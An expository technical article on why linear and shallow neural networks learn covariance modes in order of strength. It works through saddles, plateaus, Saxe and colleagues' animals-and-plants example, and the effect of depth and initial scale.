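# Incremental learning in order of covariance strength: linear networks, shallow networks and transformers

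## Two explanations of what a network learns first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step so that the network's outputs come closer to those in a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how the average error on the examples (the loss) changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step.

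During training, a network's error falls faster on some patterns than on others. A language model predicts common words well long before it predicts rare ones well. A network that sorts points in a plane into two classes first divides them with a nearly straight line and only later bends the line. A network's order of learning is the sequence in which it fits different patterns in its data during one training run. A theory of very simple networks derives this order from the covariance between inputs and outputs in the data. Two older, less formal explanations are that networks learn frequent patterns first and that they learn simple patterns first.

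### Measuring the order

To say that a network learned one thing before another, we need to define when it learned each. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked 611 words from a checklist that psychologists use to record children's vocabulary through the training of four language models. At about 200 points in each run, they computed the model's surprisal at each word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word where it occurred. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's results and counted the word as learned at the step where the curve passed halfway between chance surprisal and the lowest surprisal the model reached on that word.

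That halfway mark depends on each word's own best result, and using one fixed threshold for everything instead can change the findings. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks, from copying a word to multi-step arithmetic, in language models of different families and sizes. With a fixed accuracy threshold, the models agreed closely on the order (the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81). With a threshold set relative to each model's best score on each task, the agreement did not hold. The order of learning therefore depends partly on how the threshold is set, especially where learning curves overlap. The order is easier to define in linear networks, because progress on each pattern is a single number that rises from about zero to a known final value.

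### Frequent first or simple first

The frequency explanation is that a network learns common patterns first because each occurrence of a pattern in the data moves the weights towards fitting it. The standard example is word learning. In Chang and Bergen's models, the logarithm of a word's frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when words were learned, compared with about 1 percent in children. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compared several measures of when a model has learned a word, and on most of them models learned more frequent words earlier.

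According to the simplicity explanation, a network first learns a simple rule and then makes it more complex during training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) scattered points evenly over a disc, labelled them by which side of a wavy curve they lay on, and made 10 percent of the labels wrong. Early in training, the network's decision boundary was almost a straight line. It later followed the wavy curve, and eventually fitted the wrong labels too.

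They found something similar with photographs, where nobody can draw the boundary. On one image task, at the end of the early phase, a linear classifier (one whose boundary is flat) accounted for 80 percent of the information that the network's answers carried about the labels. A random classifier of equal accuracy accounted for 31 percent. A flat boundary thus explained most of the network's success at that stage, though the network's own boundary may not have been flat.

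The two explanations seem to compete because each seems unable to explain the other's example. The points in the disc are evenly spread, so no region is more common than another, and frequency does not seem to explain why the straight line comes first. With words, it is hard to say in what sense a common noun is simpler to predict than a rare one. The explanations also make opposite predictions when a frequent pattern is complicated and a rare one is simple. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) covers a case of this kind, with tasks that differ in both frequency and complexity. Once the differences in complexity were wide, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, and a more complex task could come after a simpler one even if it was more frequent.

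Natural data seldom separates the two explanations so cleanly. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The models' predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. This order could mean that models learn simple patterns before complex ones, since predicting from single-word frequencies requires no context. But it could equally mean that they learn frequent patterns before rare ones, since a word occurs at least as often as any particular pair that contains it.

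Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks are biased only towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature, or our way of collecting data, may favour patterns with simple descriptions. They leave the question open. The linear theory partly answers it, because one number can reflect both how often a pattern occurs and how much of the data it covers.

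### What "simple" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that frequency can be counted, while researchers define simplicity in different ways. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus and lists a range of definitions: the fewest straight pieces in the decision boundary, slow variation, the fewest parameters in a model that can learn the pattern, and the shortest computer program that produces it. Paren expects these properties to occur together in most practical cases.

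The two explanations can disagree about whether a network moves from simple to complex. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) gives the example of a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer whose boundary is always a straight line. During training, the direction of that line depended first only on the average position of each class, then also on how each class spreads around its average, and finally on finer statistics. The shape of the boundary therefore never became more complex, but the statistics it took into account did, in three stages.

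Worse, some definitions refer to learning itself. In Paren's survey, for example, features have greater "availability" when they are easier for a model to extract and use. The claim that "networks learn available features first" is then close to true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the same problem in reasoning about hypotheses and calls it "trivial simplicity". Suppose everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. One could call "the murderer is a man" simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", meaning only that it is more probable. The principle that simpler hypotheses are more probable would then be true by definition. To be informative, it needs a notion of simplicity that does not depend on the probabilities. Likewise, the claim that networks learn simple patterns first needs a notion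 of simplicity that does not depend on when the patterns are learned.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) measures a network's complexity at a given moment by its effective units. These are the smallest number of building blocks (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, depending on the type of network) that could express the function the network then computes. The count depends only on the type of network and the function, so a network with a thousand neurons has one effective unit if a single neuron could compute the same function. This definition makes it possible to test whether networks learn simpler functions first.

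### Covariance and its modes

The theory starts with linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. A two-layer network, for example, computes W₂W₁x from an input x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but linear networks are worth studying because training two matrices together is a different process from training one.

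When the loss is the squared error, the data affect the training of a linear network only through two matrices. The input-output covariance, Σʸˣ, is the average over the examples of y xᵀ, which contains the product of each output with each input. The input covariance, Σˣˣ, is the average of x xᵀ, which contains the products of the inputs with one another. If Σˣˣ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the inputs are called "white", meaning that they all vary equally and are uncorrelated. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which solved the two-layer case, calls these correlation matrices and uses sums instead of averages, which changes only the unit of time.

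A tiny data set shows what these matrices contain. Take four examples with inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the correct output be (2x₁, x₂), so that the first output is twice the first input and the second output copies the second input. Averaging the products gives

Σˣˣ = [1 0; 0 1]  and  Σʸˣ = [2 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The inputs are white, and the input-output covariance contains two separate patterns, one of size 2 and one of size 1.

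Most covariance matrices do not fall apart so visibly. The singular value decomposition finds the separate patterns in any matrix by writing it as a sum,

Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each term is a mode, which pairs an input direction v with an output direction u. Its singular value s is the mode's strength. The input directions of different modes are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. In the example, the stronger mode links the first input to the first output with s₁ = 2, and the weaker mode links the second input to the second output with s₂ = 1. In real data, a mode usually mixes many inputs and many outputs. The rank of a linear map is the number of modes it needs, and in a linear network it is also the number of effective units.

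### Saddles and plateaus

Gradient descent moves in discrete steps. Theorists usually replace it with gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the weights θ follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss. The flow stops wherever the gradient ∂L/∂θ is zero. Such a point may be a minimum or a saddle, where the loss can still fall in some direction. Wendin and Altafini (2025) survey the results for linear networks with squared error in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The loss of these networks has infinitely many saddles and global minima, but no poor local minimum in which training could get stuck permanently.

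The four-example data set gives a simple example of a saddle. With all weights at zero, the average squared error is 5. Once a two-layer network has fitted the stronger mode perfectly and the weaker one not at all, the error is 1, all from the second output. Let a and b be the first-layer and second-layer weights that carry the weaker mode, so that the remaining error is (1 − ab)². Both weights are zero, and changing either one alone leaves ab at zero, so the gradient vanishes. Raising both together lowers the error. The all-zero starting point is a saddle for the same reason.

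Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the weights change slowly and the loss curve has a plateau, a stretch where the loss barely changes. Training has saddle-to-saddle dynamics when it passes close to one saddle after another, with a drop in the loss in between. In the example, the loss would stay near 5, drop to about 1, stay there for a while, and then drop to 0.

### The claim and its conditions

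According to the theory, a linear network with at least two layers, trained by plain gradient descent from small initial weights, learns the modes of the input-output covariance one after another, from strongest to weakest. A mode of strength s takes time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn, so in the example the mode of strength 2 takes about half as long as the mode of strength 1. Modes of equal strength are learned at the same time. The cleanest proofs also assume white inputs. When inputs are correlated with one another, the strongest input-output correlation may not indicate what the network learns first.

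A network learns the modes one at a time only if its initial weights are small. Each mode then starts near zero and grows at a rate that depends on its strength, so the strongest is far ahead before any has grown large. According to Wendin and Altafini, a network that starts away from zero learns all the singular values at the same time. The change between the two regimes is gradual. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus became progressively shorter as the random initial weights became larger.

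The starting scale can also matter a good deal in practical networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier by SGD with a low learning rate, varying only the scale of the starting weights. Accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 to 58.6 percent, although every version fitted its training images almost perfectly. These results concern the finished network rather than the order of learning, but they suggest that the first condition is more than an assumption made to simplify the mathematics.

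Learning in order requires two layers because it comes from multiplying a by b. With a single weight matrix W and white inputs, gradient flow follows dW/dt = Σʸˣ − W. Starting from zero, the network's fit to a mode of strength s is s(1 − e⁻ᵗ) at time t. A stronger mode grows faster but has a larger final value, so both modes reach half their final values at the same time. There are no plateaus, and by Chang and Bergen's measure there would be no order either.

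The order of learning depends on using plain gradient descent, because other optimisers change the update. Muon, a recent optimiser that some language model developers have adopted, aims to give every mode of a weight matrix's update the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that under a simplified version of Muon, all the modes of a two-layer linear network grow at the same speed. The weak modes then finish first because they have less growing to do.

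Hardly any network in practical use meets all three conditions, and most are not linear. The ten cases start with a small linear network for which the order can be proved, then cover networks with nonlinear units, word vectors and simple forms of attention, and end with settings where the prediction fails because at least one condition does not hold.

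## A linear network learning the properties of animals and plants

The four items and seven properties below are one of the smallest data sets that a linear network learns in a clear order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used it to model how children learn such facts. The solution they published in 2013 gives the whole course of training in advance.

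| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input x is a "one-hot" code, a list of four numbers in which the current item's number is 1 and the others are 0. The correct output is that item's column of the table. Each item occurs equally often. The network has one weight matrix W₁ from the input to a hidden layer and another, W₂, from the hidden layer to the seven outputs, so its output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. At the end of training W₂W₁ equals the table, and the theory describes how this product changes along the way.

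### From the update rule to separate modes

After each item, gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW₁ = η W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ  and  ΔW₂ = η (y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. If η is small, the weights hardly move during one pass through the items, so the changes from all four items simply add up. This gives the gradient flow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣˣ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣˣ)W₁ᵀ,

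where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1/η. With sums instead of averages, the convention that Saxe and colleagues used in 2013, Σˣˣ is exactly the identity matrix and Σʸˣ is exactly the table.

The bracketed term in both equations is the residual covariance, which is the covariance between the inputs and the remaining error. Each layer changes in proportion to this term multiplied by the other layer's weights. Training starts slowly because W₁ changes very little while W₂ is close to zero, and vice versa.

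As they stand, the equations are hard to solve, because every weight affects every other. The way out is to describe the weights in terms of the modes of the table. Write its singular value decomposition as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions and S has the mode strengths on its diagonal. Then set W₁ = RB₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UB₂Rᵀ, where R is any rotation of the hidden layer. These substitutions only rotate the weights, which does not alter the course of gradient flow. With white inputs, they turn the equations into

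τ dB₁/dt = B₂ᵀ(S − B₂B₁)

τ dB₂/dt = (S − B₂B₁)B₁ᵀ.

The diagonal matrix S now stands where the table stood. If B₁ and B₂ are diagonal at the start, they remain diagonal, and no mode affects any other. Each has one number p in the first layer and one number q in the second, which obey

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Let a = pq be the strength that the mode has in the network so far (a single weight went by that letter in the earlier saddle example). Multiplying the left equation by p and the right one by q and subtracting shows that p² − q² never changes. If both numbers start out tiny, their squares always differ by a tiny amount, so p and q are almost equal by the time they reach any size. Setting p = q and applying the product rule gives

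τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

Everything about the order of learning in this network follows from this equation. While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, like money earning compound interest. The growth slows as a approaches s and stops there. Starting from a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Setting a(t) = s/2 gives the half-way time

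t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

A stronger mode has a slightly larger logarithm, but the factor 1/s in front matters far more.

### What each assumption does

White inputs prevent the modes from interacting during learning. If the inputs were correlated in arbitrary directions, Σˣˣ would not be diagonal in the basis of modes, and progress on one mode would change the residual on the others.

The requirement that B₁ and B₂ start out diagonal gives each mode its own hidden direction from the start. Random weights do not meet this requirement, and Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that with them the modes also compete. The first-layer weights of one mode and the second-layer weights of another push each other apart until different modes use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. In their simulations, this competition shifted the learning times somewhat, but the curves from small random weights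 still followed the formula closely.

Equal strength in the two layers is a milder assumption. The weights into and out of a wide hidden layer form vectors with many random entries of similar size, so the vectors have about the same length. When p and q differ slightly, the learning time is still roughly proportional to 1/s. The only real exception is when p starts exactly equal to −q. Then p and q both shrink to zero and the network ends up at the saddle, but even the slightest deviation lets it escape.

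The learning rate has to be well below 1/s₁, where s₁ is the strength of the strongest mode, or the weights would change too much within one pass. The solution also assumes that the initial weights are very small. The next case covers how larger initial weights and additional layers affect learning.

### The table worked out in full

The modes of this table can be found by hand, by counting the properties that each pair of items shares. Every item has three properties. The canary and the salmon share two (growing and moving), the oak and the rose share two (growing and having roots), and an animal and a plant share only growing. For a contrast between groups of items, s² is the total number of properties an item shares with each item on its own side, including itself, minus the total it shares with each item on the other side. For animals against plants, s² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the strength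 is √3. For canary against salmon, s² = 3 − 2 = 1. For the pattern in which all four items are on the same side, s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

With a₀ = 0.001, the half-way times are as follows.

| What the mode captures | Strength s | Half-way, two layers | Half-way, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ | 0.69τ |
| animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ | 0.69τ |
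| canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |
| oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |

If each mode were complete before the next began, the network with only the shared mode would give the same answer for every item, the average of the four columns. That average is 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving and for having roots, and 0.25 for each of the other four properties. With the animal–plant mode added, the canary and the salmon would both get 1 for moving, 0 for roots, and 0.5 each for flying and swimming. The last two modes would then distinguish the items within each kind.

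The total squared error starts at 12, the number of ones in the table. Learning a mode of strength s removes s² of this error, so the total would fall from 12 to 5, then to 2, then to 0.

The stages overlap at this starting strength. When the shared mode is half learned, the animal–plant mode has reached 9 percent of its final value and the two weakest modes 2 percent. A mode takes 2.2τ/s to go from 10 to 90 percent, whatever the starting strength. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself, and the steps become sharp as those weights approach zero. In their own run on this table, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used 16 hidden units and a starting strength of 0.0001, and multiplied all entries by 2.8. Their simulated curves matched the formula.

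The network's predictions for some facts get worse before they get better. For example, its prediction that a salmon flies should be 0. The shared mode contributes up to 0.25 because one item in four flies, and the animal–plant mode contributes up to another 0.25 because half the animals fly. Only the canary–salmon mode, which contributes −0.5, cancels them, and the network learns it last. With the values above, the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation. The total error falls throughout, but the fastest way to reduce it temporarily raises the error on this one fact.

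### The same table with one layer

In a one-layer network, as explained earlier, all modes reach half their final values at the same time, which here is τ ln 2, or 0.69τ. The contrast with two layers is clearest in terms of the fraction f = a/s of a mode that the network has learned. With one layer,

τ df/dt = 1 − f,

and the strength s has dropped out. With two layers,

τ df/dt = 2s f(1 − f),

and it has not. Growth now also depends on what has already grown, so a head start compounds.

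The one-layer network also never assigns the salmon a property it lacks. Its weights move in a straight line from zero to the table, and every correct entry rises at the same pace. At 0.69τ it gives 0.5 for "canary flies" and still 0 for "salmon flies". By then the two-layer network has learned only about 1.5 percent of its strongest mode.

The order depends on unequal mode strengths in the data as well as on the second layer. If the table had only its last four rows, each item would have one property of its own and share none with the others. All four modes would then have strength 1, and the two-layer network would learn them together at 3.45τ.

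### What makes a mode strong

When m items all have the same n properties, they form a block of ones in the table. If no other item has those properties and the m items have no others, the block is a single mode of strength √(mn). The number of items and the number of properties affect the strength equally, so one property shared by four items gives a mode of strength 2, as do four properties that belong to a single item.

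In this example, the frequency and simplicity explanations both describe the same fact, that the network learns modes in order of strength. Growing is the most frequent property in the table and dominates the strongest mode, as the frequency explanation predicts. But frequency only partly determines strength, since a single item with many properties of its own can produce a mode as strong as one produced by a property that every item shares. The simplicity explanation also fits if simplicity is measured by rank. The network's map goes from rank one to rank two and then, because the last two modes are equally strong, to rank four. At each completed stage it is the closest map of that rank to the table. A network with only two hidden units would therefore stop after separating animals from plants, and would never distinguish a canary from a salmon.

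Real tables are noisier. Saxe and colleagues hid categories in large random tables, where members of a category have its properties with probability p and everything else occurs with probability q. Whether a linear network can find a category of m items and n properties among M items and N properties then depends on one number, which they call the category's coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × mn/√(MN).

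At or below C = 1, the network does not recover the category at all, because the random entries produce modes that are just as strong. This threshold is low. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties exceeds it even if members have each of those properties only 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. The formula holds for large tables.

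A mode's strength depends on the whole table, so it is hard to guess from any single item. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, the preprint of the 2019 article, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) added one property to the four-item table, something like "brightly coloured", and gave it to the canary and the rose. The animal–plant mode keeps its strength of √3. The next mode now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak, with a strength of about 1.36, and the last one separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose. The network therefore learns to distinguish the salmon from the canary through different modes, although the salmon's own properties have not changed.

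### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The items in the four-item table form a small family tree, and the same learning order holds for larger trees. To prove this, Saxe and colleagues generated data by imitating evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree as +1 or −1, chosen at random, and passes down to the items at the tips, with a small probability of changing sign on each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore end up with similar properties.

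They calculated that, apart from one mode that is the same for all items, each mode contrasts the branches below a single fork. A mode's strength depends only on the height of its fork, and higher forks have stronger modes. For trees with many branches at each fork, the time to learn the distinctions at level l is proportional to √(M_l/Δ_l), where M_l is the number of branches at that level and Δ_l is how much more similar two items are if their last common ancestor is at that level instead of one level higher. If every fork has B branches and these gains in similarity are equal, each level takes about √B times as long to learn as the one above it.

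In the four-item case, let each item have similarity x to the other item of its own kind and y to each item of the other kind, where the similarity of two items is the sum of the products of their properties. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode exactly when x is greater than y. The network therefore learns the broad distinction first as long as a canary resembles a salmon more than it resembles an oak, which is also the condition for the items to form a tree with animals on one side and plants on the other.

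When the similarities do not follow the tree, the order can change. If birds and fish had opposite properties, so that x was negative while y was zero, the network would learn to separate them before it separated animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues found that, for the same reason, negative similarity between categories at a middle level of a hierarchy can make the network learn that level first. The network learns stronger modes first, so it learns broad distinctions before fine ones only when the broad distinctions have stronger modes.

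The order of learning depends on how the items are arranged. For items spaced around a ring, such as places along a coast, the modes are waves. If nearby items are similar and distant ones less so, the network learns the broadest spatial differences first and the finer ones later, according to Saxe and colleagues. This fits a different definition of simplicity, in which simple patterns are those that vary slowly.

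### Nonlinear networks and children

Before the linear theory was developed, the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a nonlinear network on a richer set of animals and plants and tracked how its hidden layer represented each item during training. The representations started out close together. Animals separated from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from one another.

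The linear solution produces the same sequence because each item's position in the hidden layer along a mode is √a times the item's share in that mode. In the four-item example at 2.6τ, the squared distances from the canary are about 1.6 to the oak and 0.3 to the salmon. By the end of training, they are about 2.7 and 2. Saxe and colleagues show pictures of the linear and nonlinear networks' changing hidden layers side by side, and the two look much alike. The networks were trained on different data and compared by eye, so the comparison supports the order of the splits but not their exact timing.

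Saxe and colleagues had already published a closer test in 2013. They trained a linear network and a nonlinear one on 32 items from a five-level tree, each with 1,000 properties. The nonlinear network's hidden units applied the tanh function, which is almost linear near zero and flattens out for large values. The researchers measured how much of each mode was present in the outputs over time, and the nonlinear network's curves rose much as the formula predicted.

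They warned, with good reason, that the match probably depends on the problem. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so the theory should describe the beginning of training well. It may no longer apply once the weights are large enough for the curvature of tanh to matter. The task also had a linear solution, so it could be solved without the network's nonlinearity.

The comparison with children is looser. Children also generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, according to developmental studies cited by Saxe and colleagues, including work by Keil and by Mandler and McDonough. Children's knowledge can also stay much the same for a long time and then change abruptly, and along the way they may believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. A two-layer linear network reproduces all of these patterns with four items and a fixed set of facts, whereas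 a one-layer network reproduces none of them. The two-layer model shows that the patterns need no special mechanism, but not that they have the same cause in children, since no one fitted the model to developmental data.

One well-known finding seems to contradict the broad-to-fine order. People learn and use middle-level names such as "bird" faster than broader ones like "animal" or narrower ones like "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies usually involve older children and adults, while the broad-to-fine order appears before children can speak. They add that some names are more frequent than others. But they acknowledge that middle-level categories often come first even in experiments with made-up categories and controlled frequencies. They explain those results by suggesting that neighbouring categories have opposite properties. This is possible, but a theory that allows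 either order is testable only if someone measures the similarities between the items beforehand.

### The objection to white inputs

With one-hot inputs, a canary is no more like a salmon than it is like an oak, so the network has to learn every similarity from the properties. In real perception, related items often look alike, and photographs of two birds share many pixel patterns. If the proof works only when the inputs have nothing in common, it may have little bearing on networks that learn from images or text.

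Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli reply in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2019 article that the model starts at a late stage of processing. Its input could be the output of an image-recognition network that has already identified the item. In the brain, it could be the input to the hippocampus by way of the dentate gyrus, a region thought to make similar patterns more distinct. They add that one-hot codes are only a convenience, because any code in which different items have perpendicular input vectors of equal length gives exactly the same learning times, even if every input unit is active for many items.

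The reply makes the assumption more plausible for this model but narrows what the model explains. Some other process must already have learned to tell a canary from a salmon, and the theory does not cover the order in which that process learned such distinctions.

A stronger answer is to drop white inputs and see what is left. The modes still evolve separately if the inputs vary independently along the same directions that the modes use, even if they vary more along some than along others. The equation for each mode becomes

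τ da/dt = 2a(s − δa),

where δ is the variance of the inputs along the mode's input direction. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, used the solution for this case to study data sets in which items share some features, such as size and colour, and also have labels of their own. The rate of growth is still 2s/τ. The variance changes the final value, which is now s/δ, and affects the half-way time only through the logarithm. For a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.001, doubling the variance from 1 to 2 moves the half-way time from 3.45τ to 3.11τ.

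The variance of the inputs has a second, less obvious effect, because it is part of s. A covariance is large when the output depends strongly on the input or when the input varies a lot. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network that computes how much wider than tall a rectangle is. If the two sides tend to be long or short together, their difference varies little, and the network takes longer to learn the same rule.

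In 2013, Saxe and colleagues tested whether real inputs line up with the task in this way. They used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with the identity of the digit as the output, and found that the condition held approximately. MNIST is a single, simple data set, so this result doesn't show how often the condition holds for real inputs in general. When the input correlations don't line up with the modes, the equations no longer separate and this solution does not apply.

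## A deep linear network started near zero

When a deep linear network starts with weights close enough to zero, its loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each sudden drop. The two-layer solution for the animals and plants also produces these steps when the starting strength is tiny. But that solution assumes that each mode has its own hidden direction from the start, and it covers only two layers. For random weights and deeper networks, the steps are easier to explain by the saddles that the weights pass during training.

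The four-example data set with outputs (2x₁, x₂) is enough to show the whole sequence. Its inputs are white, and its two modes have strengths 2 and 1.

### Escape from zero

Suppose a two-layer network starts near the saddle at zero, with small random weights. Its output is still close to zero, so the residual covariance is practically the whole input-output covariance, and gradient flow simplifies to

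τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀΣʸˣ  and  τ dW₂/dt = ΣʸˣW₁ᵀ.

These equations are linear, and the part of the weights along a mode of strength s grows exponentially, as e^(st/τ). The part along the strongest mode grows fastest, so the weights of all the hidden units gradually turn towards that mode, whatever their initial directions.

This turning does not show in the loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) studies a network with white inputs whose second layer starts at zero and whose first layer starts with random perpendicular weight vectors, all of the same small length. Making that length smaller increases the time the weights take to reach a visible size, but hardly changes the time they take to turn towards the modes. The weights have therefore already turned by the time the loss first drops, so a good deal of learning can happen while the loss is flat.

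### The approach to a rank-one saddle

Once the strongest mode dominates, the weights of the hidden units are nearly proportional to one another. Gradient flow preserves exact proportionality. If all the incoming and outgoing weights of one unit are three times those of another, its updates are also three times as large, so the ratio never changes. A wide network in this state behaves like a network with a single hidden unit. With white inputs, such a network can do no better than fit the strongest mode.

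In the example, the network then computes (2x₁, 0), which puts it near the saddle with error 1 described earlier. The network's map has rank one there, and the residual covariance is [0 0; 0 1].

Near this saddle, the equations for the remaining weights have the same form as those near zero, with the residual covariance in place of Σʸˣ. The weaker mode, which has been growing exponentially all along, eventually becomes large enough to noticeably affect the output, and the error drops from 1 to 0. With more modes, the network repeatedly learns the strongest remaining one, and the rank of its map rises by one each time. A linear network with a single output has only one mode, so its loss can drop in this way only once.

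### How well the modes separate

The network comes close to the rank-one saddle only if the other modes are still small when the strongest one has grown. Zhang and colleagues calculated how small they are. Let the initial weights be independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation ε. When the part of the weights along the strongest mode reaches order one, the rest is of order

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁),

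where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the strongest and second-strongest modes. The exponent follows from the growth rates. The strongest mode needs a time of τ ln(1/ε)/s₁ to grow from ε to 1. In that time the second mode's part of the weights grows by a factor of ε^(−s₂/s₁).

When ε = 0.001 and the second mode is half as strong as the first, the rest is about 0.03. If the second mode is 90 percent as strong, the rest is about 0.5, and the network learns the two modes at nearly the same time. Separating them as well as in the first case would require initial weights of about 10⁻¹⁵.

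The theorem concerns the simplified equations near zero. Zhang and colleagues extend the reasoning to later saddles less formally, and their simulations agree with it. When they made the strengths of three modes more similar, the plateaus became shorter. When the three strengths were equal, only the first plateau remained, and the network went straight from rank zero to rank three. Adding hidden units made little difference as long as there were enough to represent every mode, because the separation is between directions that all the units share.

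This qualifies the simplicity explanation, since a linear network passes through every rank only if the data have well-separated mode strengths.

A network with a smooth loss curve may still be learning its modes one after another. Martin and colleagues studied networks with more and more modes packed into the same range of strengths. In the limit, the separate steps in the loss merge into a continuous decline, but the network still learns the modes strictly from strongest to weakest.

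### What additional layers do

Suppose that each of L layers carries a mode with the same weight p, so that the mode's strength in the network is a = pᴸ. Each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error times the product of the other L − 1 weights, so dp/dt = p^(L−1)(s − a), with time in units of τ. The chain rule then gives

da/dt = L a^(2−2/L)(s − a).

Setting L = 2 recovers the earlier equation, 2a(s − a), and L = 1 gives s − a, which has no plateau. With two layers, a small mode grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. With three or more, the percentage itself is tiny at first and rises as the mode grows. The saddle at zero is flatter, because the first reduction in the loss depends on a product of L small numbers. Integrating the equation while a is small gives an escape time, for L above 2, of about

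a₀^(−(1−2/L)) / ((L − 2)s).

The time is still proportional to 1/s, but it now depends on a power of the starting strength instead of its logarithm. Solving the full equation for the two modes of the example gives these half-way times:

| Layers | Starting strength a₀ | Half-way, s = 2 | Half-way, s = 1 | Weaker mode when the stronger is 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 12% |
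| 3 | 0.001 | 4.66 | 9.14 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 3.63 | 6.91 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 49.7 | 99.1 | 0.0008% |

At a starting strength of 0.001, the two-layer network has no real plateau between the modes. The weaker mode passes 10 percent at time 2.35, slightly before the stronger one passes 90 percent at 2.45. In the three-layer network, the stronger mode passes 90 percent at 4.99 and the weaker one doesn't pass 10 percent until 7.95, which leaves a plateau about 3 units long. The weaker mode takes about as long to rise from 10 to 90 percent in both networks (2.2 units with two layers and 2.0 with three), so the extra layer mainly delays the start of that rise. Reducing the starting strength a thousandfold roughly doubles the times with two layers and multiplies them by almost eleven with three.

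Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) proved this difference formally in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*. They count two modes as learned incrementally if the stronger is nearly complete before the weaker has made much progress. The starting strength needed for this shrinks exponentially as the two mode strengths approach each other in a two-layer network, but only polynomially in a network with three or more layers.

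When two modes have similar strengths, a two-layer network must start much closer to zero than a three-layer network to learn them in clear stages. With cut-offs of 90 and 10 percent and a weaker mode of strength 1, a two-layer network must start below about 0.0007 and a three-layer network below about 0.014 if the other mode is twice as strong. If the other mode is only 10 percent stronger, the three-layer limit falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁵ and the two-layer limit to about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, which is too small to use in practice. Gissin and colleagues conclude that clear stages are hard to see in two-layer networks, while deeper ones can show them at realistic initial scales.

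Both the equation and the theorem assume that the layers are already aligned on the directions of the modes and that each mode has the same strength in every layer. A deep network with random weights has to reach that state first, and many of the open theoretical questions are about how it does so.

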